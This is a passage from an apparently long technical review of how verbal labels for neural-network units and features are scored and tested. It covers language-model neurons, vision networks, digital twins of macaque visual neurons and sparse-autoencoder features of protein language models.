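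The describer might still use the sequence when it has no annotations. One could test this by removing the annotations and then shuffling the sequence. If shuffling lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.20, that would show that the describer can use the sequence and that the annotations had been hiding this. If the score stayed at 0.45, the describer would be getting it without using the order of the amino acids, perhaps from its language prior. In either case, a simple classifier extracts much more information from the same embedding, although the comparison is a little unfair if the describer was never trained without annotations.

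Suppose the describer writes that a protein cuts other proteins "because of histidine 57, aspartate 102 and serine 195". These residues (individual amino acids in the chain) do carry out the chemistry in the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin, so for that protein the explanation is correct, and a biochemist would find it plausible. But it is probably not faithful, because the model's accuracy barely changes when shuffling scatters these residues. The describer could have taken the function from the annotations and the residues from textbooks, which often mention them together.

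An average effect of 0.01 still allows for exceptions, so the explanation needs to be tested on this particular protein. One test is to replace the three residues and see whether the answer changes more often than after replacing three others, as Lu and colleagues did for active sites. Another is to add ten amino acids to the start of the chain, after which a description that follows the sequence should cite residues 67, 112 and 205.

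### Predicting a unit's responses from its label

A label for a unit implies a prediction about which inputs will activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the example of a unit that responds to pets. Shown two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit responds only to the dogs and the cat.

- *Precision* is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the unit. The label "animal" scores 3/6 and "dog" scores 2/2.
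- *Recall* is the share of activating inputs that match the label. "Animal" scores 3/3 and "dog" scores 2/3.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of inputs that both match and activate, divided by the number that do either. "Animal" scores 0.5, "dog" 0.67 and "pet" 1.

If a unit responds to pets, the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well on precision, so a test needs both measures. Much early work effectively measured only recall, because researchers showed people the inputs that activated a unit most and asked whether the label fitted.

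In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues set a stricter standard. They audited a project in which Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each label, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity, then correlated the prediction with the real activity. About 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these top-scoring labels.

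They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text. To check whether the neuron was inactive on any text that fit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write sentences around them. To check whether it was active on other text, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the label. They checked the resulting test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

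Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall was 0.50, and the mean F1 score, which combines the two for each label, was 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contained information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. The test is somewhat harsh, since it counts any activity above zero as a response.

The errors were often systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to days after the word "on" but tended not to respond to days elsewhere in a sentence. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to large ones.

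Why had such labels scored above 0.8? Bills and colleagues' score used only ten text excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If a fraction n of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that the five random ones reveal the error is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

With n at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

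### Intervening on internal activity

Huang and colleagues' other test was for use, not just encoding. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts that it completes reliably, such as "The year after 2023 is". They then ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", copied a neuron's value from that run into the run with 2023, and checked the answer. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the answer in this task. For a base prompt b and a source prompt s, the intervention succeeds if

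output(b, with the neuron's value from s) = output(s)

The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured it on 256 pairs per task, with two tasks for each of several common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places. These concepts covered 80,000 of the labelled neurons. The researchers intervened on groups of the neurons that GPT-4's labels tied most confidently to the concept. For comparison, they used random groups and groups chosen because their measured activity matched the concept.

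Huang and colleagues found that on most tasks, neurons picked using GPT-4's labels had no more effect than random ones. Tasks involving numbers were the exception, but neurons picked using the labels still did much worse than those picked by measured activity. This comparison slightly favours measured activity, because they selected those neurons using the test inputs. They found no task in which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons that best matched the concept, which is still hundreds of neurons.

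Bad labels are therefore only part of the reason for the failure. If hundreds of neurons carry the year, changing one may have no effect because the others still carry the old value, which is the redundancy problem again. Huang and colleagues concluded that single neurons may be the wrong thing to label. They also doubted whether ordinary language is precise enough, since over 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food.

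Interventions also have limits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that a network's internal components nearly determine one another, so changing one alone usually creates a combination that no real input would produce. Silencing a unit is also less informative than copying in a value. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that a drop in performance after silencing shows that the unit matters, but not that its label is right. A label based on the inputs that activate a unit may also predict its effects poorly. *ADAG* (2026), a later system for labelling language-model neurons, separately describes the text that activates a neuron and the words the neuron promotes.

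### Better scores, and stimuli made from the label

Later work largely supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion of high scores. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label by damaging correct labels. They randomly removed half of the inputs that counted as matching the label, or added enough to double their number. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they calculated it half on top-activating inputs and half on random ones, which helps explain the gap that Huang and colleagues found. The failures mostly involved units that respond rarely, which sparse autoencoders produce by design.

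They also compared the scores on units whose function is known, such as the output unit for an image class. Correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Sampling half of the inputs from the top reduced this to 0.66.

Instead of searching for inputs that match a label, researchers can generate them. *CoSy* (2024) has an image generator draw pictures from a unit's label and compares the unit's response with its response to ordinary control photographs. *LINE* (2026), which uses this test, describes two scores. One measures how well the unit's activity separates the two sets of pictures. The other is

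(mean response to generated images − mean response to controls) / standard deviation of the controls

Testing a label on generated inputs works even when no existing dataset covers the label, but it favours labels that are too narrow. A unit that responds to all cats will respond strongly to generated black cats, so "black cat" scores well. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this bias affects evaluations with generated inputs in general, because nobody has marked which other inputs also fit the label. The generator may also draw something the label doesn't describe. Some researchers go further and rebuild an entire signal from its description.

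### Comparing with something that cannot understand

A good score means little unless one knows what a trivial method would score. For a system that writes descriptions, the natural comparison is a nearest-neighbour lookup, like the one Lu and colleagues compared with Prot2Text-V2. Fang and colleagues mention a simpler majority-vote lookup, which returns the most common answer among matching training cases. If a lookup scores as well as the model, the benchmark doesn't show that the model can do more than retrieve, though the model may still work differently.

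One can test labels of internal features by comparing them with labels from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised networks, had another language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested whether the labels predicted where the features were active. As another control, they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

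Label scores were near chance when the input was noise, as they should be. But labels for the randomised networks often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. These labels may still have been accurate, because features in the randomised networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe but has little to do with anything the network learned. Features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

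The overlap may be partly specific to text. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that individual words already correspond to rare, meaningful concepts, so even a random network preserves some of that structure, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare in the data. Researchers who label features of images, proteins or brain recordings therefore have to run the random-weight comparison on their own data.

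## Do verbal labels fit the units of vision networks and visual cortex?

Most methods for labelling a unit in an image network collect the images that activate it most, describe what those images share, and score the description. Network Dissection, a 2017 system, took its labels from a fixed list of concepts that people had outlined in photographs. It gave each unit the concept whose outlines best overlapped the regions where the unit was active. Later methods used free-text descriptions because a unit may respond to something that nobody thought to put on the list.

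### Describing what the exciting images share

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced a system called MILAN. It represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, and masks each image to show where the unit's activity is above its 99th percentile. One unit in a scene classifier, for example, responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. MILAN looks for the description d that maximises

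log p(d | E) − log p(d)

E is the set of masked images. The first term uses the probability that a person would describe the active regions in E as d, and the second uses the probability that a person would give the description d to an arbitrary unit. The difference is the *pointwise mutual information* between the description and the active regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes given the images.

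An ordinary captioner uses only p(d | E), the probability of a description d given a unit's images E, so it tends to pick phrases that fit almost anything. Suppose people would describe a unit's images as "similar colour patterns" with probability 3% and as "grass near animals" with probability 2%. A captioner picks the first phrase. But if people use the first phrase for 2% of all units and the second for 0.01%, the images make the first only 1.5 times more likely than usual and the second 200 times more likely. Pointwise mutual information ranks phrases by this ratio, so it picks "grass near animals".

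At full strength, the penalty also discourages common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions read badly. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply log p(d) by 0.2 and choose among 50 captions that already have a high p(d | E). In the example, "grass near animals" is 200 times rarer, but its advantage is now only 200^0.2, or about 2.9. It still wins, but it would lose if people were five times as likely to describe the images as "similar colour patterns" than as "grass near animals". Vague labels can therefore still win, and MILAN does produce some.

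MILAN estimates both probabilities from 60,000 descriptions by crowd workers, three for each of 20,000 units in seven networks. To test it, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's labels for that network with the workers' descriptions. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of two texts. On one image classifier, MILAN scored 0.38, MILAN without the penalty for generic phrases scored 0.34, and Network Dissection scored 0.24. Across four classifiers, the penalty raised the score by between 0.01 and 0.08.

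The crowd workers had seen only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so agreement with them doesn't show how the unit responds to other images. Oikarinen and colleagues also object that this kind of test assumes each unit has one correct description. Hernandez and colleagues present the results as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the labels are reliable. Their examples include plain errors, such as MILAN labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes and omitting cupcakes from its description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

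### Matching words in a shared space

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid the need for human descriptions by using CLIP, the model that places images and text in one space. The user supplies a long list of candidate words, and CLIP measures how well each word fits each image. The method then looks for a word that fits the images that activate the unit better than it fits images in general. Oikarinen and colleagues write the basic form of the score as

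score = Σ [ log cᵢ − λ log mean(c) ]

Here cᵢ measures how well the word fits image i. The sum is over the images that activate the unit, while the mean is over all images. CLIP-Dissect uses a softened version of this score. The second term has the same purpose as p(d) in MILAN.

For example, suppose the first two of four images activate the unit and λ is 1. The word "texture" fits all four images at 0.8, so its score is 0. The word "stripes" fits them at 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.4, so its score is log 2 + log 1.5, or about 1.1. "Stripes" scores higher even though "texture" fits the two active images at least as well.

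Oikarinen and Weng report that their method labels output units more accurately than earlier methods did. The correct label for an output unit is the name of its image class. For units inside the network, where no correct label is available, they describe the results as qualitatively good. Unlike MILAN, their method can produce the label "grass near animals" only if that phrase is on its list.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

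Both methods write a label without testing it on new images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA, which tests candidate labels before choosing one. MAIA prompts GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to write short Python programs that call a set of tools. One tool finds the 15 photographs that excite a unit most, others generate new images from text or edit existing ones, and another measures the unit's response.

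Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain bow ties. MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer matters, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the response drops. It continues running such experiments until it is ready to write a description. A model that has already formed a guess may interpret later results too favourably to that guess, so MAIA can also ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which has not been shown the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

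Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to label 100 units in each of three vision networks. Human experts labelled a quarter of these units using the same tools. GPT-4 then wrote image prompts from each label, some for images that should excite the unit and some for neutral images. A separate copy of GPT-4 chose the prompts that fitted each label best and least, and the researchers measured the unit's response to the resulting images. MAIA's labels predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

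They also built 85 artificial units whose behaviour they had specified in words. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two unrelated concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who compared labels with the true description preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. This supports the first result without relying on whether a generated image excites a unit. However, the artificial units cover only simple concepts that existing software can find in an image.

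MAIA's labels were worse when it had only real photographs or only generated images than when it had both, and they improved when it had a stronger image generator.

In another experiment, MAIA's choice of units improved a classifier of dog breeds. The training images mostly paired each breed with a particular background, and the test images changed the pairings. MAIA chose 22 of 50 informative units in the last layer as responding to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only those units was right on 83.7% of test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen statistically from the same data. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had images with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA did not have. The experiment tests MAIA's choice of units, but not the wording of its labels.

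Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision, because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. The image tools also sometimes fail to draw what MAIA requests, so a unit may respond weakly because the picture is bad rather than because MAIA's guess is wrong. Later systems keep the basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) replaces GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse variables from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds per unit but tells it to prefer small experiments of one to three prompts or edits. Small samples may therefore remain a problem within each round, even if evidence accumulates across rounds.

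### Testing labels with generated pictures

*CoSy*, the benchmark that tests labels with generated pictures, also compared existing labelling methods. Its main score, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance level.

The benchmark's developers first had to check that networks respond normally to generated images. For 50 output units from each of four image classifiers, they generated pictures of the matching class. These pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the class did, but the responses overlapped heavily. Correct class names scored 0.98–0.99 and randomly chosen ones 0.44–0.49, so the benchmark can at least be used to distinguish correct labels from random ones.

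They then tested labels for 50 units in a late layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC per network ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which builds labels from the category names of an image dataset, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and MILAN ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, which is close to chance. INVERT has a slight advantage on this measure because it chooses labels by maximising AUC on real images. On the benchmark's other score, which compares average responses, CLIP-Dissect came first in five of the six networks.

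Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the image generator, because MILAN often produced labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". But *CoSy* argues that this also counts against the labels, since an explanation should be understandable. The benchmark also tested successive layers of one classifier, and all the methods scored lower on the earlier layers, where units respond to simpler patterns that are often hard to describe in everyday language. MILAN and another method, FALCON, did no better than chance.

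Tests of scoring methods by Oikarinen and colleagues make the high scores less convincing. When they removed half of the inputs that matched a correct label, correlation dropped for 99% of units, as it should. The version of AUC that *CoSy* uses dropped for only 53%, and the difference in average responses dropped for 60%. Both of these scores almost always dropped when they added wrong inputs, so the scores can detect a label that is too broad but often miss one that is too narrow.

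A stricter score alone wouldn't solve the problem, because it would penalize a correct label whenever the unit responded to an ordinary photograph that fits the label but hasn't been marked as a match. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did with text. Alternatively, a separate model could judge whether each photograph fits the label.

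These problems affect the good results in *CoSy* more than the bad ones. A label can score well by being too narrow, but narrowness doesn't explain a score near 0.5. Except where the generator failed, MILAN's labels described images that left the units no more active than usual. The labels from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT mostly named something that excites the unit, but they may have left out other things that do. MAIA's test on real units has the same limitation, since Oikarinen and colleagues class its score as closely related to the difference in average responses.

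### Neurons in the macaque visual cortex

Neuroscientists also try to describe what individual brain cells respond to. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fairly simple formulas capture the angle and scale of the edges that excite a neuron. No comparable general formula exists for V4, an intermediate area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and combinations of features. Lad and colleagues tested whether language could describe V4 neurons instead. Their system describes what a neuron responds to in general, whereas systems that decode text from brain recordings describe what the animal saw at a given moment.

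A monkey can't look at a million pictures, so the researchers used *digital twins*. A digital twin is a network fitted to a recorded neuron that predicts the neuron's response to new images. They kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to unseen images had a correlation above 0.4. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). For each neuron, they then took the following steps:

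1. They ran 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, through the twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. They used the low end only for neurons active enough at baseline for suppression to be visible (343 in V1 and 166 in V4).
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, read captions of these images and wrote a hypothesis about what excites the neuron and, where relevant, what suppresses it. The instructions asked for concrete terms, such as a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye.
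3. Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 drew the pictures.
4. A search rotated each picture through the full circle, shifted it slightly and changed its size by up to 10%. It kept the version with the most extreme predicted response.
5. The researchers checked where the best picture's response fell among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini worked from captions because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images, especially when the images share only a contour or an angle. It didn't revise a hypothesis after the test, but the researchers refined the instructions on a small set of V4 neurons that they held out for this purpose.

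As a control, they applied the same search to random photographs. The table shows the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold.

| Test | Neurons | Images from hypothesis | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 excitation, above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 excitation, above 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 suppression, below 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
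| V1 excitation, above 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 excitation, above 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 suppression, below 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The hypotheses for V1 mostly mention edges, their angle and spacing, and contrast, which agrees with decades of research. Those for V4 combine shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron, for example, seems to respond to round, glossy, eye-like forms. The pictures generated for it included such forms but did not show that the background colour can vary.

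Lad and colleagues offer possible reasons for the weak suppression results in V1. An image can fail to match a neuron's preferred pattern in many ways, and a single description may not cover them all. Ordinary language may also be too coarse to specify exact angles and spacings, or the current models may describe and draw them badly. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

Lad and colleagues also asked whether neurons with similar activity get similar descriptions. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was by activity and by embeddings of the images, captions and hypotheses, then correlated the results. In V4, similarity in activity correlated at 0.52 with similarity between the images and at 0.36 with similarity between the hypotheses. In V1, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.23. All four were far higher than the correlations they got after shuffling the neurons.

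Some of the information that seemed to be missing from the V4 hypotheses was probably in the text, but the text embeddings failed to capture it. When the researchers compared images generated from the hypotheses instead of the hypotheses themselves, the correlation with neural activity rose from 0.36 to 0.43, even though Imagen generated the images using only prompts based on those hypotheses.

### How much the macaque result shows

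All of these responses are predictions, because Lad and colleagues did not show the generated pictures to a monkey. They call that test an essential next step. They point out that other researchers have confirmed similar twins' predictions in living animals. That makes the method credible, but it doesn't confirm these hypotheses. The 96.1% for V4 covers only neurons that the twin predicted well, so the researchers have a successful excitation hypothesis for about half of all the V4 neurons they recorded.

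The models may also make the same mistakes. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin builds on a network trained on similar images, and Gemini and Imagen probably learned from many such images too. A feature common in ImageNet is easy for Gemini to describe, for Imagen to draw and for the twin to recognise, whether or not the real neuron responds to it. Random photographs did much worse on the same twin, so shared training can't explain the whole result. But Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the hypotheses may not hold for other kinds of images, such as scientific images or art.

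The gap between hypothesis images and random ones may also be smaller than the table suggests. A hypothesis succeeds if the best of its 15 pictures passes the threshold. By definition, one random photograph has a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would do so for

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

of neurons, even without any rotation or resizing. The reported 8.8% is so much lower that the control probably didn't give random images the same number of attempts. At the 99th percentile, the same calculation gives 14%, which is still far below the 84.4% for hypothesis images in V4, although the search would raise it. The hypotheses therefore very likely contain real information about the neurons, but the 99th percentile is better evidence for this than the 95th.

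The search may also supply information missing from the words. V1 neurons are sharply tuned to the angle of an edge, and the search tries every angle, so a hypothesis with the wrong angle can pass as easily as one with the right angle. Lad and colleagues included the rotations because Imagen can't reliably draw an edge at a neuron's preferred angle. They found that the hypotheses generally described what excites a neuron better than its position, size or orientation. A high score in V1 is therefore stronger evidence that a neuron responds to a sharp edge than that it responds to an edge at 30 degrees.

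Even if the twin's predictions are correct, an image that excites a neuron doesn't show that the label is complete. The 95th percentile is also a fairly low threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above it, while the hypothesis came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues note that their pictures may excite a neuron less than those 15 images do, and they suggest comparing the two directly.

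### Units with several meanings

A label is most likely to be incomplete when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as responding to one concept *or* another, so a label that names only one is too narrow. Tests with generated images tend to miss this kind of error.

Suppose the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes responds equally strongly to both and to nothing else, and that each appears in 1% of the comparison photographs. Pictures drawn from the label "dog faces" would get a stronger response than the 98% of photographs that show neither, for an AUC of 0.98. Pictures drawn from "dog faces or cupcakes" would get the same score. If someone marked which photographs contain each object, intersection over union would be 0.5 for the first label and 1 for the second.

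The mistake can also arise when the images are selected, before any label is written. If the unit responds slightly more to dog faces than to cupcakes, the 15 images that activate it most may all show dogs, which would give MILAN and Gemini no evidence of its response to cupcakes. This is more likely with a larger image collection, because it contains more dog pictures to fill the top 15. MAIA can test other images, but it will miss the response to cupcakes unless it includes them in its tests.

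The macaque study is open to the same error. Lad and colleagues say their results support the view that individual neurons have clear meanings, but don't settle whether neurons instead contribute mainly as part of a population. However, a neuron with two unrelated preferences would pass the excitation test even if its hypothesis described only one of them. The suppression hypotheses make the descriptions fuller, but they describe what lowers the neuron's response, so they would not reveal a second thing that excites it.

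The twins could help answer this without new recordings, because they have already predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. For each neuron, researchers could take the 12,000 photographs (1%) with the strongest predicted responses and have people or a separate model judge how many fit the hypothesis. If many don't, the researchers could check what the exceptions have in common. Finding mostly cupcakes would suggest a second meaning, while finding other round, glossy objects would suggest that the original description was too narrow.

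## Do verbal labels fit the features of protein models?

Swiss-Prot's curators have marked active sites, binding sites and other known regions in many proteins, so researchers can check a label such as "zinc-binding site" position by position. Simon and Zou's InterPLM uses these annotations first to match the features of ESM-2 to known biological concepts, and then to help a language model write free-form descriptions of features.

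### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2, using five million protein sequences. Each autoencoder has 10,240 features, 32 for every unit in the layer. (The paper's results section gives 10,420, which appears to be a misprint.) They scaled each feature's activity from 0 to 1, counted it as "on" above a threshold, and compared the "on" positions with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

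The usual F1 score is unfair to very specific features. For example, one feature is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of DNA-cutting enzymes. It has perfect precision, but the annotated domain (a section of the protein that folds as a unit) is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain:

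precision = active positions inside the concept / all active positions

recall = domains with at least one active position / all domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The recombinase feature now scores 1. A feature counts as a match if its F1 is above 0.5 in both halves of a set of 50,000 proteins.

This threshold is fairly lenient. A feature that activates in every domain can pass with up to about two thirds of its active positions outside the concept. Three features matched "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in bacterial membranes, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, but the other two respond to beta barrels more generally, so the label is too narrow for them.

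The adjusted recall also raises the totals considerably. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Boltz-2, a model that predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together. In one layer, the autoencoder's features matched 29.1% of the concepts when recall was measured per position and 53.2% when it was measured per complex. For the ordinary units of a mid-sized ESM-2, the share rose from 0.8% to 19.7%.

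InterPLM found 2,548 matching features in its best layer and only 46 matching units, but this gap is partly because the autoencoder has many more features than there are units. About 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of units. The range of concepts is better evidence for the autoencoder, since the matching features covered 143 concepts and the matching units only 15.

Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid, much as features of Heap and colleagues' randomised text models responded to one or a few tokens. They made six training attempts per layer on the shuffled model and 20 on the real one, but that can hardly explain the difference between zero matches and thousands, so the matches depend on something ESM-2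 learned.

### Descriptions written by Claude

Simon and Zou had Claude label a random sample of 1,200 features. For each feature, Claude received a table of about forty proteins. The feature's activity was near its maximum in about ten of them, zero in ten, and spread between those levels in the rest. The table listed each protein's name, family, function and site annotations from Swiss-Prot, along with the feature's highest activity in that protein and the positions where it was most active.

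Claude wrote a description and a one-sentence summary of each feature. It then used the description to predict the feature's highest activity in each of a new set of proteins, which it received with their Swiss-Prot information. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, so for a typical feature the predictions account for about half of the variation. The correlation was 0.98 for one label, the Nudix box (a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes).

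Claude had the annotations both when it wrote a description and when it used one, so a family name may be enough to score well. One description, with a correlation of 0.80, names glycosyltransferases, which are enzymes that attach sugars, and places the activity on glycine, alanine or proline, around positions 280 to 450. Claude could predict the activity in a new protein just by checking whether the protein's entry called it a glycosyltransferase. The positions could be wrong without lowering the score, because the test used only the highest activity in each protein.

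Simon and Zou found that how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept barely correlated with how accurate its description was (0.11). They take this as a sign that Claude can describe features whether or not the annotations cover them. But the 433 concepts did not include protein names, families or descriptions of function, all of which Claude saw. A feature that matched no concept could therefore still be easy to label by family.

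One of Simon and Zou's examples fits this suspicion. The feature responds to a helix built from repeats of six amino acids. Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate this helix, which occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude's predictions for the feature were less accurate, and Simon and Zou suggest the same reason.

The choice of test proteins also favours labels that are too broad, a problem Huang and colleagues found in the scoring of neuron labels written by GPT-4. If 500 of the 50,000 proteins are glycosyltransferases but the feature is active in only 100 of them, ten randomly chosen inactive proteins would include at least one of the other 400 glycosyltransferases only about 8% of the time, so the test would rarely reveal that the label "glycosyltransferase" is too broad.

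A stricter test would hide the names and annotations and have the predictor use only the sequence to predict where the feature is active. It would also include relatives of the active proteins. A review of InterPLM on PREreview, a preprint review site, asks whether a feature's activity at a supposed functional site changes in relatives that lack the function. For example, Claude's Nudix label mentions metal-binding residues that the enzyme needs to function. If the feature stayed equally active in relatives that cannot bind the metal, "Nudix box" would still be a good label, but the remark about metal binding would be unsupported.

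Some apparent errors come from missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. A feature that marks one amino acid in the Nudix box was highly active in a protein with no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, which combines several protein databases, records a Nudix motif in that protein, so precision measured against Swiss-Prot may be somewhat too low. The PREreview reviewers ask whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have found the missing annotation anyway. If so, the feature is accurate but adds little to what biologists can already do.

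### Choosing the labels before training

InterPLM trains the features first and looks for names afterwards. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reversed the order by reserving some of the autoencoder's features for chosen concepts, such as "sodium ion transport". During training, a simple classifier learns from annotated proteins which direction in ESM-2's activity predicts each concept. The reserved feature then uses the same direction with an adjustable length:

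w(feature) = eʳ × w(concept)

The autoencoder can change r to reconstruct ESM-2's activity better, but it can't turn the direction away from the concept. If the classifier predicts that a concept is present, the method also forces the corresponding feature to be at least as active as the average unreserved one. Further training terms encode known relations between concepts, such as one being a special case of another.

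Liu and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict protein functions. On AUC, where 0.5 is chance, ProtSAE scored 0.797 and the best ordinary autoencoder scored 0.565. A linear probe on ESM-2's own embeddings scored lower than ProtSAE on AUC (0.751) but higher on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.522 against 0.487). ProtSAE's labels are therefore about as good as a probe's, and each reserved feature is roughly a probe itself.

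The labels also fit because training keeps the features tied to them. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error adjust the directions too, reconstruction improved slightly and AUC fell sharply. Apparently, the directions most useful for describing ESM-2's activity differ slightly from those that match curators' concepts. A reserved feature shows that ESM-2 encodes a concept, but it is weaker evidence that the concept is one of the model's own categories. The method also requires a list of concepts in advance.

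### Patterns without a name

Most InterPLM features match no Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou report that these concepts label less than 20% of features across layers, presumably on average, since the best layer reaches 25%. Biologists have named relatively few short functional patterns in proteins. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, a curated collection of them, had only about 350 entries as of 2025.

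When a pattern has no established name, its label has to describe it in other words, such as "glycines near a sugar-binding site". Researchers can still test whether the label predicts the feature's activity, but no database entry can confirm that the pattern is a real biological unit. The label may also describe something that often occurs with the pattern instead of the pattern itself. For example, if a feature responds to an unnamed bend found mostly in kinases, a language model given forty protein records will probably label the feature "kinase".

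Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, try to avoid this by describing the shape of the protein where a feature is active. They trained new autoencoders on the same small ESM-2. They then calculated 44 numbers for the stretch of 21 positions around each amino acid, using structures predicted by AlphaFold. These numbers include how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many contacts it makes, and roughly which amino acids it contains. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active.

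Geometry was significantly related to 84–94% of features, but a statistically significant relationship can still be too weak for a useful label. A typical feature is active at about 1% of positions, so random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) of about 0.01. A classifier that scores 0.05 is clearly better than chance, but most of the positions it picks out are wrong.

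| Layer | Features significantly related to geometry | Share of these with PR-AUC above 0.3 | Share of these with PR-AUC above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

Even in layer 4, geometry predicts only about 17% of all features reasonably well. Setlur and colleagues focus on features above 0.3. They report that the strongest predictions depend mainly on the shape of the chain rather than on its amino acids.

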